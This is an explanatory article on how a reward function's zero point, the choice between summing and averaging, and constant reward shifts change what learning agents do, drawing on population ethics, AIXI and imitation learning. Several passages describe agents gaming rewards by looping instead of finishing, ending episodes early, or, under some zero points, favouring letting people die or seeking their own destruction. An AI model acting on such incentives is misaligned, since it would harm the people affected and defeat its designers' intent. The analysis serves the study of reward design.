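# The welfare zero point and population size in utilitarian reward functions

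## What a utilitarian reward has to fix when the population can change

A utilitarian reward function scores an artificial agent by the welfare of everyone its behaviour affects. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare, counting each individual's welfare equally, and reward functions are a standard way to give a learning machine a goal. If the number of individuals is fixed, a designer who can measure welfare has little left to decide. But some agents can change that number. A planning model may recommend policies that alter birth rates, a program may be able to launch more programs, and almost any agent that acts in the physical world could let somebody die. Such an agent's behaviour depends on two choices that make no difference in a fixed population: which welfare level scores zero, and whether to add the scores or average them.

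### Reward, return and welfare

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action based on its current *state* (a description of its surroundings), the surroundings move to a new state, and a function that the designer wrote outputs a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time. This sum usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Some work, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), instead uses the long-run average reward per time step.

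A *welfare level* is a number for how well a life, or a period of it, goes for the person living it. If three people have levels of 3, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, their levels sum to 17 and average about 5.67. A utilitarian reward could be either number, and researchers have used both. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), which studies games where learning agents can cooperate or defect, measures group welfare by the unweighted sum of all players' rewards. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) also calls its "utilitarian social welfare" a sum, but it weights the expected utility of each type of person by the probability of that type, which makes the result an average because the probabilities add up to 1.

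*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models from human feedback, cites a well-known argument for adding utilities, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences obey them too and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of individuals, for which the sum is the average multiplied by a constant, so it gives no reason to prefer the sum to the average when the population can change.

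### Three rules for populations of different sizes

The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that choosing utilitarianism for a fixed population does not settle which theory to use when the population can change, because many different theories give the same ranking whenever the population is fixed. Three of these theories matter most here. In what follows, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the welfare levels of n individuals.

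- Total rule: (w₁ − z) + (w₂ − z) + … + (wₙ − z), where z is the *zero point*, the welfare level that the reward function scores as 0.
- Average rule: (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.
- Critical-level rule: (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (wₙ − α), where α is the *critical level*, the welfare level at which adding a life makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

The total rule goes back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he asked what a utilitarian should want if a larger population would be less happy on average, a question he said nobody had formally raised. His answer was to weigh the happiness of the extra people against what the others lose. Population should therefore grow until total happiness, the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, is greatest. Sidgwick contrasted this with the point at which average happiness is greatest,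 which "political economists of the school of Malthus" often seemed to assume was the right target. The economist Francis Edgeworth likewise treated population as something to optimize in his 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus*, which listed the number of people among the quantities to choose for the greatest possible happiness.

Scholars still dispute whether Sidgwick drew the right conclusion from utilitarian premises. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) counts the passage on population as one of three errors that Sidgwick introduced within a few pages.

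Sidgwick needed a zero point to state the rule, so he defined one. Pleasure counts as positive and pain as negative, equal amounts cancel, and a life scores zero when the two balance. He then assumed that the average human life is above zero, because most people act as if death were among the worst of evils. This evidence is indirect, since people may dread dying for reasons that have little to do with their balance of pleasure over pain. The assumption matters because the same formula would have called for fewer people if he had judged the average life to be below zero.

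A century later the philosopher Derek Parfit named the total rule's best-known implication the *repugnant conclusion*. For any population, however good its members' lives, the total rule ranks some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living above it. With the zero point at 0, three people at 3, 6 and 8 total 17, and a crowd of 171 people at 0.1 each totals 17.1. According to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Parfit's criticism prompted the search for alternatives, because the average rule, the only other widely known candidate, avoids this conclusion but has defects of its own. Blackorby and Donaldson had proposed the critical-level rule in 1984. With α at 2, the three people score 11, while each member of the crowd scores −1.9 and the crowd as a whole scores about −325.

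### What moving the zero does

If a designer raises the zero point by c, each person's score falls by c, so the sum over n people falls by cn. With three people and c = 5, the sum falls by 15, whatever their welfare levels are.

The drop does not affect the choices of an agent that can only shift welfare among these three people. Suppose it can raise the person at 3 to 5 by lowering the person at 8 to 7. With zero at 0, the total goes from 17 to 18, and with zero at 5, it goes from 2 to 3, so the gain is 1 either way. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) state in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that, in general, adding the same number to everyone's utility, or multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number, does not change a utilitarian ranking of a fixed population.

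Now compare two populations, X and Y, of different sizes. Let Sx and Sy be the sums of their welfare levels on the original scale, and nx and ny the numbers of people. With the zero point at c, X beats Y by

(Sx − Sy) − c(nx − ny).

The second term vanishes only if the sizes are equal. If X is the larger population, it ranks higher when c is below (Sx − Sy)/(nx − ny) and lower when c is above it. So each comparison between populations of different sizes flips at one zero point, and a designer free to put the zero anywhere could get either result. Only the added constant matters, since multiplying every score by a positive factor still leaves the ranking unchanged.

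Suppose the agent in the example can add a fourth person with welfare 4, remove the person with welfare 3, or leave the population empty. The welfare of those who remain does not change.

| Rule | As things stand (3, 6, 8) | Add a person at 4 | Remove the person at 3 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, zero at 0 | 17 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Total, zero at 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, zero at 10 | −13 | −19 | −6 | 0 |
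| Average | 5.67 | 5.25 | 7 | undefined |

With the zero point at 0, the agent scores highest by adding the fourth person and lowest with an empty population. With the zero point at 10, the order reverses, so an empty population scores highest, followed by populations of two, three and four. With the zero point at 5, the agent gains 2 by removing the person at 3 and would lose 1 by adding the person at 4. In general, adding the fourth person raises the reward if the zero point is below 4, and removing the person at 3 raises it if the zero point is above 3. Both changes therefore raise the reward when the zero point is between 3 and 4.

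Under the average rule, the ranking of populations with at least one member does not depend on the zero point, because raising the zero point by c lowers every average by c, whatever the population's size. The effect of adding or removing a person depends instead on how that person's welfare compares with the others'. Removing the person at 3 raises the average to 7 even if that person's life is not bad, and a standard objection to averaging stems from this.

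A designer can mistakenly put the zero point at the top of the scale by scoring people on how far they fall short of a perfect 10, or by writing the objective as a sum of individual losses to minimize. An absent person adds nothing to a sum, just like a person exactly at the zero point. If everyone alive falls short of that point, each person's absence always counts as an improvement.

A recent proposal for AI systems has this shape. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would have an AI promote human power instead of welfare. They measure a person's power I in bits, by how many goals that person could attain: someone who can choose among eight goals for sure has 3 bits. The power of a group at a given moment is

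P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits yields P = 3, and two such people yield P = 2. Every added person with finite power makes the sum inside the logarithm larger and P smaller. With no people at all the sum is 0 and P is infinite. One of the axioms behind the formula in effect asks for this, since it requires that adding an "all powerful" person leave P unchanged; in the terms used above, the critical level sits at infinity. The purpose of the axiom is to keep attention on the disempowered, which has nothing to do with population size.

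Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise "in very large contexts", but a household might be large enough. A death lowers P if the dead person stays in the sum with next to no power, but raises P if that person drops out. Their model has a single fixed set of humans, which fits keeping the dead in the sum, but a programmer who sums over whoever is alive at the moment would make P rise when someone dies.

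This dependence is why Greaves calls the total rule "well-defined only relative to a choice of zero point". In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) showed that avoiding impossibility results requires stronger assumptions about what welfare numbers mean when the population varies than when it is fixed. Knowing that one person gains twice as much as another loses is enough to apply the total rule to a fixed group, but deciding whether an additional person should exist also requires knowing that person's welfare relative to zero.

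### Neutral level, zero point and critical level

A natural zero point is the welfare level at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. This is called the *neutral level*, and much of the literature on population ethics assigns it the number 0. Blackorby and colleagues describe a neutral life as one that is as good as a life without any experiences. They avoid defining it by comparison with never existing because, on their view, a person who never exists has no interests, so nobody gains or loses by coming into existence.

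The neutral level concerns how well lives go. The zero point is part of the arithmetic, and may differ from the neutral level because of a choice of units or an unexamined default. The critical level follows from the whole rule. Under the total rule it always equals the zero point, since a person at that level adds nothing to the sum. Under the average rule it is the current average, so it can change. In the example, it is 5.67 with all three people present and 7 once the person at 3 has gone.

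Suppose that the neutral level on the 0 to 10 scale is 2. If the designer leaves the zero point at 0, the reward goes up when the agent creates someone at 1, whose life is bad for that person. If the designer puts it at 5, perhaps because 5 is the middle of the scale, the reward goes down when the agent creates someone at 4, whose life is good. The total rule with zero at 5 is the same formula as the critical-level rule with α = 5. Blackorby and colleagues argue for critical levels above neutrality as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but a designer who centres the scale adopts the same ethical position without arguing for it.

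A case of Parfit's that they discuss shows how much this choice can matter. A parent can spend resources on a disabled child or have a second child and spend the resources there. With zero as the neutral level, the first option gives welfare levels of 6 for the parent and 5 for the child, and the second gives 6 for the parent, 0 for the first child and 6 for the second. The sums are 11 and 12, so the total rule favours having the second child. Subtracting a critical level of 2 from each person's welfare gives scores of 7 and 6, which favours helping the first child instead. The two options tie at a critical level of 1, slightly above neutral, and any higher level favours helping the first child.

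In cost-benefit analysis, where the data are incomes, economists have found that the zero of a welfare scale may not represent a neutral life. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, consider a rule that takes welfare to be proportional to income and adds it up. The rule assigns zero welfare to a life with no income, but a person needs some positive income to reach neutrality. The rule therefore counts it as an improvement to add people whose income is positive but too low for a life worth living. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson point out that the rule looks like classical utilitarianism but is not, because its zero does not represent neutrality.

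They also prove that the problem is not limited to this rule. Suppose a ranking uses only incomes and must apply at any prices. If all prices and incomes double, everyone is exactly as well off as before, so rescaling all incomes must not change the ranking. The income at which an added person makes no difference must then rescale too. If all incomes shrink far enough, this critical income falls below the cost of a neutral life. The only ranking that avoids this is one on which every added person, however well off, makes things worse.

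### Rewards that accumulate over time

So far each person has had one number. A reinforcement learning agent, however, receives a reward at every time step. The simplest utilitarian reward is the sum of the scores of everyone alive at that step, and the return adds up these rewards over time. A person who lives for forty years therefore contributes forty yearly terms of the form w − z, with later ones discounted.

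Preventing a birth removes all forty terms from the return, while ending the life after thirty years removes only the last ten. Apart from any effects on other people, the return doesn't otherwise distinguish the two acts. With zero at 5, the agent avoids a loss of 1 per year by never creating the person at 4 and a loss of 2 per year by ending the life of the person at 3, so it gains more reward per year from the killing. With zero at 0, both acts reduce the agent's reward. If the objective is the long-run average reward per step, only lasting changes in the population affect the score, because any single life contributes a finite sum whose share of the average shrinks toward zero over time.

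Population ethics mostly avoids treating death and non-creation alike by assigning one welfare level to each whole life. Blackorby and colleagues explain that, under this approach, killing shortens a life but does not reduce the number of people who ever live. They warn that the same principles, applied to single periods, may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living. In their example, the average rule applied to one period favours painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below the average, as long as no one else is affected.

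The critical level can also be set per lifetime or per year. Suppose the neutral level is 0 per year and a person would live forty years at a welfare level of 4, for a lifetime total of 160. With a lifetime critical level of 200, this life contributes −40. With a yearly critical level of 5, it contributes −1 in each of the forty years, which also totals −40. Leaving discounting aside, both versions imply that the agent should not create this person.

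The lifetime and yearly versions can recommend different actions once the person exists. After thirty years, the person's lifetime total is 120. The lifetime version gives 120 − 200 = −80 if the person dies then and −40 if the person lives a full life, so the agent should keep the person alive. The yearly version gives −30 for death at thirty and −40 for the full life, so the agent should let the person die. A designer can get the lifetime version by subtracting 200 in the year of birth and nothing afterwards. Subtracting 5 a year for each person currently alive is easier to program, but it produces the yearly version.

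## How a constant shift in reward makes an agent prolong or end its own episode

Even an agent that affects nobody else can often affect how long its own run lasts. Most reinforcement learning takes place in *episodes*, runs that end when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. Rewards stop when the episode ends, so the number of steps plays the same role in total reward as the number of people does in total welfare.

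### What a longer episode is worth

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and a designer adds the same number b to the reward of each step. The return rises by

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting, adding a constant b to the reward at every step raises the total reward of a T-step episode by bT. If every course of action leads to an episode of the same length, the best one stays the best. But if the agent can affect T, the shift gives it an added incentive to prolong the episode when b is positive and to end it sooner when b is negative. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice, the shift adds 100b to the discounted total for an endless episode.

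Suppose an agent can finish a job on the tenth step for a reward of 1, idle until a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps, or quit after one step. With no other rewards and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 0.91 and the other two options are worth 0. If a constant b = 0.02 is added to the reward at every step, finishing is worth 1.10 and idling 1.27, so the agent idles. It prefers idling whenever b is above about 0.017, which is small compared with the reward for the job, and quits after one step if b is below about −0.107.

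Russell and Norvig (2010) give such switching points for a small grid world in *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, with one blocked square, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The right-hand column has two exits, worth +1 in the top corner and −1 just below it. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward R, and rewards are not discounted. The book's standard value for R is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps receives a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

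| Reward per step (R) | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round where the short way passes the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all, even if that means walking into walls again and again |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits forever |

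The ranges leave gaps where other policies are best. Russell and Norvig mention six more policies and set the search for them as an exercise. The *Making Complex Decisions* exercises include the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. This value is the expected reward at the exit plus R times the expected number of steps. Plotted against R, each policy's value is therefore a straight line whose slope is the expected number of steps. The best policy at a given R is the one whose line is highest there. As R rises, a line can be overtaken only by a steeper one, so raising R never reduces the expected number of steps under the best policy.

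If the exit values stay fixed, adding 0.05 to the standard step reward of −0.04 produces an agent that never leaves. Its total reward is infinite because rewards are not discounted. Subtracting 0.05 instead makes the agent risk the bad exit to save time.

Gao (2021) works through the same grid in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* and points out that discounting can represent the risk that an episode ends early. A γ of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance that the next step never happens. On this reading, a step that never happens contributes 0 to the return, although nobody assigned it a reward.

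### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) finds such an unassigned zero in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent reinforcement learner. AIXI is a theoretical standard that no computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return.

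At each step, AIXI receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. This is because its hypotheses are programs, some programs run forever without producing another percept, and no general method can tell which ones will. Mathematicians call such a deficient distribution a *semimeasure*. Earlier work had treated the missing probability as a technical matter. Martin and colleagues interpreted it as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

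probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts).

They compared this with the more familiar way to represent death, an absorbing state that the agent can never leave. For any environment with missing probability, they added a "death percept" to make a second environment whose probabilities add up to 1. This percept arrives with exactly the missing probability, carries a reward of 0, and repeats forever. The new terms in the expected return are all multiplied by 0, so every policy has the same value in both environments (their theorem 5). An agent that maximizes its expected return will therefore act the same way in both. This means an agent whose model includes missing probability treats death as worth 0, even though that value isn't specified in its design.

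Whether death's value of 0 is good or bad for an agent depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues began with AIμ, an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment from the start. If no reward is ever negative and at least one available action has a value other than 0, that action's value must be positive, so AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so AIμ takes a fatal action as soon as one is available (theorem 8).

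Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first case into the second by moving the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Suppose the agent would receive 0.9 at every step while alive. If values are scaled so that a constant stream of rewards is worth the same as one of those rewards, life is worth 0.9 and death is worth 0. After the subtraction, life is worth −0.1 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In theory that uses ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy, which is why Martin and colleagues called their result surprising.

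The switch disappears if the subtraction also applies to the reward for death. With an explicit death state at −1, the agent compares −0.1 with −1, and life is still better by 0.9. All the probabilities now add up to 1 and every future goes on forever, so the subtraction lowers every policy's value by the same amount.

If the rewards measure the agent's own welfare, death scores the same as an endless life at the zero point. If zero is in the middle of the reward range, the agent stays alive only as long as it expects the good steps ahead to outweigh the bad ones, after discounting. As with other people's lives, this is reasonable only if the zero point is the neutral level of welfare.

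Martin and colleagues suggested using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence, and nobody would need to specify what triggers the shutdown. They called the proposal tentative because an agent that seeks its own destruction is also dangerous, and it is hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

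AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Each time it survives a risky step, a hypothesis on which that step was safe becomes more probable relative to the true one. Only its death would be evidence against that hypothesis, and it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimated probability of death, along the path it actually takes, goes to zero however dangerous the environment is (theorem 11). It may still expect other actions to be fatal. In their example, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, and an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

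### Adding a constant without changing the choice

Setting the reward for death explicitly is one instance of a general method. If the designer adds b to the reward at every ordinary step, they can keep adding b at every step after the episode ends. The extra reward then totals b/(1 − γ), however long the episode lasts. Equivalently, the designer can add b/(1 − γ) instead of b on the last step. With b = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this adds 2 to the last step's reward. In the example with three options, the returns from finishing, idling and quitting then all rise by exactly 2, and the agent finishes the job.

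Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a whole family of harmless additions of this kind in 1999, under the name *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the "potential", to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When these terms are summed over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the last state has potential 0, the return changes by −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot influence.

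A constant bonus of b almost fits this form. If every ordinary state has the potential −b/(1 − γ), a move between two of them adds b to the reward. But the move into the final state, whose potential is 0, must add b/(1 − γ). A designer who adds only b on the last step leaves out most of this final reward, and the agent can make up for the missing amount by prolonging the episode.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

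In these examples, somebody chose the constant. In *imitation learning*, where an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert, the sign of the reward can depend on which of two similar-looking formulas the programmer uses. A method from 2016 called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two programs against each other. One of them, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they come from the expert. The other is the agent, which earns more reward the higher D is. Two formulas for the reward were in common use:

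- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
- log D, which is never positive

Both formulas increase with D, so both give a higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. But at D = 0.5, where the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, the first gives a reward of +0.69 and the second gives −0.69. Since the end of an episode counts as 0 by default, the first formula rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and the second rewards it for ending the episode.

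Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed with a three-state example that the positive formula can make an agent avoid finishing a task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and from there to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Let r₁ be the reward for the step from 1 to 2 and r₂ the reward for the step to the goal. The step back never appears in the expert's recordings, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a reward of about 0. The two returns are

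- expert: r₁ + γr₂
- detour: r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The expert's route earns more than the detour only if r₁ < r₂(1 − γ²)/γ. With γ = 0.99, r₁ would have to be less than about 2% of r₂. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so D = 1/2 and r₁ = 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so D = 2/3 and r₂ = 1.10. This makes r₁ 63% of r₂, so the expert's route earns only 1.78 while the detour earns 2.44. An agent that shuttled between the two states forever would earn about 35. With these rewards, the expert's route beats the detour only if γ is below about 0.73. In a footnote, Kostrikov and colleagues credit the 1999 paper on shaping with an early description of this kind of looping.

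Negative rewards cause the opposite problem in tasks where the agent is supposed to keep going, such as walking without falling over. Each step lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent gets a higher total by falling early and ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues stopped giving the end of an episode a value of 0. They added an absorbing state to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, marked by an extra number in the state description. The discriminator then scores this state like any other. If the expert regularly reaches the end and the agent does not, the absorbing state gets a high reward. The value of the last step becomes its own reward plus the discounted sum of all the rewards in the absorbing state. This sum has a closed formula, but using it made training much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step.

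Their experiments also tested how well an agent could score from the sign of the reward alone, without any imitation. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward and the expert's recordings had no influence. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has imitated the expert.

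Two tasks with a simulated robot arm tested the opposite case. In one, the arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets provided the demonstrations. The agent failed completely with the positive formula and no special treatment of the episode's end, even with 600 demonstrations. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when the absorbing state had a learned reward.

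Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*. They simplified the loop calculation by assuming a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step away from the goal can collect R and finish, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, for a discounted return of γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is at least as good if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ ≥ 0.618, and most applications use a value close to 1.

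They also noticed a gap in the 2018 remedy. An episode can end in success or failure, but both lead to the same absorbing state. If the expert always succeeds, that state has a high reward, and the agent can collect it by failing.

Jena and colleagues proposed a "neutral" reward instead, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If a wrong action earns −R instead of 0, looping next to the goal is worth −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. They tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the agent can end an episode only by reaching the goal. In the other three, it can also end the episode by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or stepping into lava. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

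| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive formula clearly failed, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. In Empty, the negative formula succeeded every time even with an untrained discriminator, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. The neutral formula's advantage over the negative one is less certain, because each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each. The comparison with the 2018 method is indirect, because Jena and colleagues reimplemented it with a different learning algorithm.

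The argument for the neutral formula assumes a discriminator that rewards the agent for every correct action. Early in training, the agent rarely acts like the expert, so the discriminator easily distinguishes the two and D is mostly below 0.5. The neutral reward is then negative at nearly every step. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem in 2018 in an earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which used the same formula. They observed that its agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

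Later results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) support the same conclusion. The paper compares eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 matches the expert. The positive formula scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all six. The neutral formula did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, but scored about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and 0.32 on BipedalWalker. The negative formula also did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, and it matched the neutral formula's scores to three decimals on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. We would expect this match if both agents had learned to fall over immediately. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, an episode ends only at a time limit, so the agent cannot change the episode length T and the sign of the reward should not matter.

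Four of the six tasks end early when the robot falls, so a bias toward survival helps on them. Wang saw a conflict between the positive formula's success and the findings of 2018, but Kostrikov and colleagues had already said that the formula worked well on such tasks. A positive reward was not enough by itself, since the formula eᴰ, which always gives at least 1, failed on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang guessed that giving a reward of at least 1 for movements nothing like the expert's disrupts early learning.

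### Subtracting the average reward

Programmers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, which can also shift them. *Debugging RL*, a help page for the machine learning library PyTorch, suggests keeping rewards between −1 and 1, or normalizing them with a running mean and standard deviation. Suppose a programmer stretches rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 1] by doubling them and subtracting 1. An agent that earned 0.4 per step now earns −0.2, so it now does better by ending its episode, if it can.

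Notes on a 2017 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, advise scaling rewards but not shifting them, because a shift affects the agent's "will to live". The code file *reward scaling*, which builds on code from OpenAI, follows the same rule by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of their rolling discounted sum without subtracting the mean.

Subtracting the average reward is useful in tasks that never end. In *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from each new reward. Adding c to every reward in an endless task raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ). This doesn't change which actions are best, but the learning algorithm has to estimate a large number before it can learn the small differences in value that determine those actions. In one of the paper's examples,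 an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three moves, for an average of 1 per move. With γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centering reduces these to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. These shifts leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned at very different speeds in the five versions. With centering, it learned about equally well in all of them.

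Naik and colleagues warned that centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, can change a task that ends. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal as fast as possible. The average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward 0 and all policies equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

With a utilitarian reward, the effect also depends on whether the program subtracts the average from the total reward or from each person's score. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare level of 6, so the total rule with a zero point of 0 gives a reward of 600 per step. If the program subtracts 600 from the total reward, adding a person at 6 still raises it by 6, and losing one lowers it by 6. If the program instead subtracts 6 from each person's score before adding them up, the zero point moves to 6, and adding a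 person at 5 lowers the reward.

Even centering the total can remove the agent's incentive to prevent extinction if the episode ends when nobody is left. Keeping all 100 people alive at welfare 6 earns 600 per step before centering and 0 after it, while extinction earns 0 either way. If the agent expects welfare to stay slightly below the past average, it gets more reward under centering by letting everyone die.

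Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centering with five well-known algorithms on larger tasks, mostly simulated robots and Atari games. Without centering, all five did poorly when a large constant was added to every reward. With the version Naik and colleagues had recommended, added constants made little difference, and performance improved on many tasks and held steady on the rest. Setting γ very close to 1 still reduced long-run performance, though much less than without centering, whereas in the smaller experiments from 2024 centering had removed this harm.

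To study tasks that never end, Wan and colleagues changed what happens when a simulated robot falls. Normally, a fall ends the episode and the agent gets no more reward. In their version, the robot returns to a starting position, the agent loses 10 points, and the rewards continue. Adding a constant to every reward no longer affects how hard the agent should try to stay upright, because it collects the constant both before and after a fall. Agents trained this way earned more in the never-ending version than agents trained on ordinary episodes, because they chose more rewarding actions even though those actions made them fall more often. Raising the penalty made the agents fall less, and in some cases also increased their overall reward.

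## Agents that can create other agents

A constant shift in reward changes an agent's behaviour when the agent controls how long its episode lasts. If the agent can also create other agents, it controls how many scores enter the reward at each step. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) gave learning agents this control in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by adding a "spawn" action to games previously used to study fixed-size teams.

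### A predator-prey game with a spawn action

In the main experiment, predators hunt 42 prey on a 21-by-21 grid. Two predators must have the same prey within range to capture it, so they have to cooperate. The game starts with two predators, and any predator can use its turn to spawn another on a random empty square, up to a total of ten. The game ends when no prey are left or after 100 steps.

Each capture is worth 5 points. At every step, all living predators receive the same reward, which is a payoff for captures minus costs. Each predator pays 0.01 per step, and those alive split the cost of any new predator equally. Sharma and colleagues compared two payoffs:

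- Undivided payoff: each living predator receives the full 5 points for every capture.
- Divided payoff: each living predator receives 5/n points for every capture, where n is the number of predators alive.

The *joint return* adds up the returns of all predators, as the total rule does. The *per-agent return* is what one predator receives. All living predators receive the same reward, so the per-agent return follows the average. Before costs, a team that has all its members from the start and catches all 42 prey earns the following returns:

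| Predators | Undivided: each | Undivided: joint | Divided: each | Divided: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 420 | 105 | 210 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,260 | 35 | 210 |
| 10 | 210 | 2,100 | 21 | 210 |

Under the undivided payoff, a new predator adds 5 points to the joint return for every later capture, even if it never helps with one. If the spawn cost is 50 and its step costs total at most 1 point, 11 later captures are enough to offset both. Under the divided payoff, a capture adds the same amount to the joint return whatever the team's size, so a new predator can offset its costs only by helping the team catch more prey. With a spawn cost of 10, that takes up to three extra captures.

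The calculation is different for an agent trained on its own return. Under the divided payoff, a third predator reduces each founder's share of a capture from 2.5 points to 1.67. The founders then break even only if the team catches 50% more prey, before counting any penalty for spawning.

Sharma and colleagues trained teams with several standard methods. In independent Q-learning (IQL) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' separate value estimates and train the sum, so they maximize the joint return. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, trains the agents with a central value estimate based on what all of them observe.

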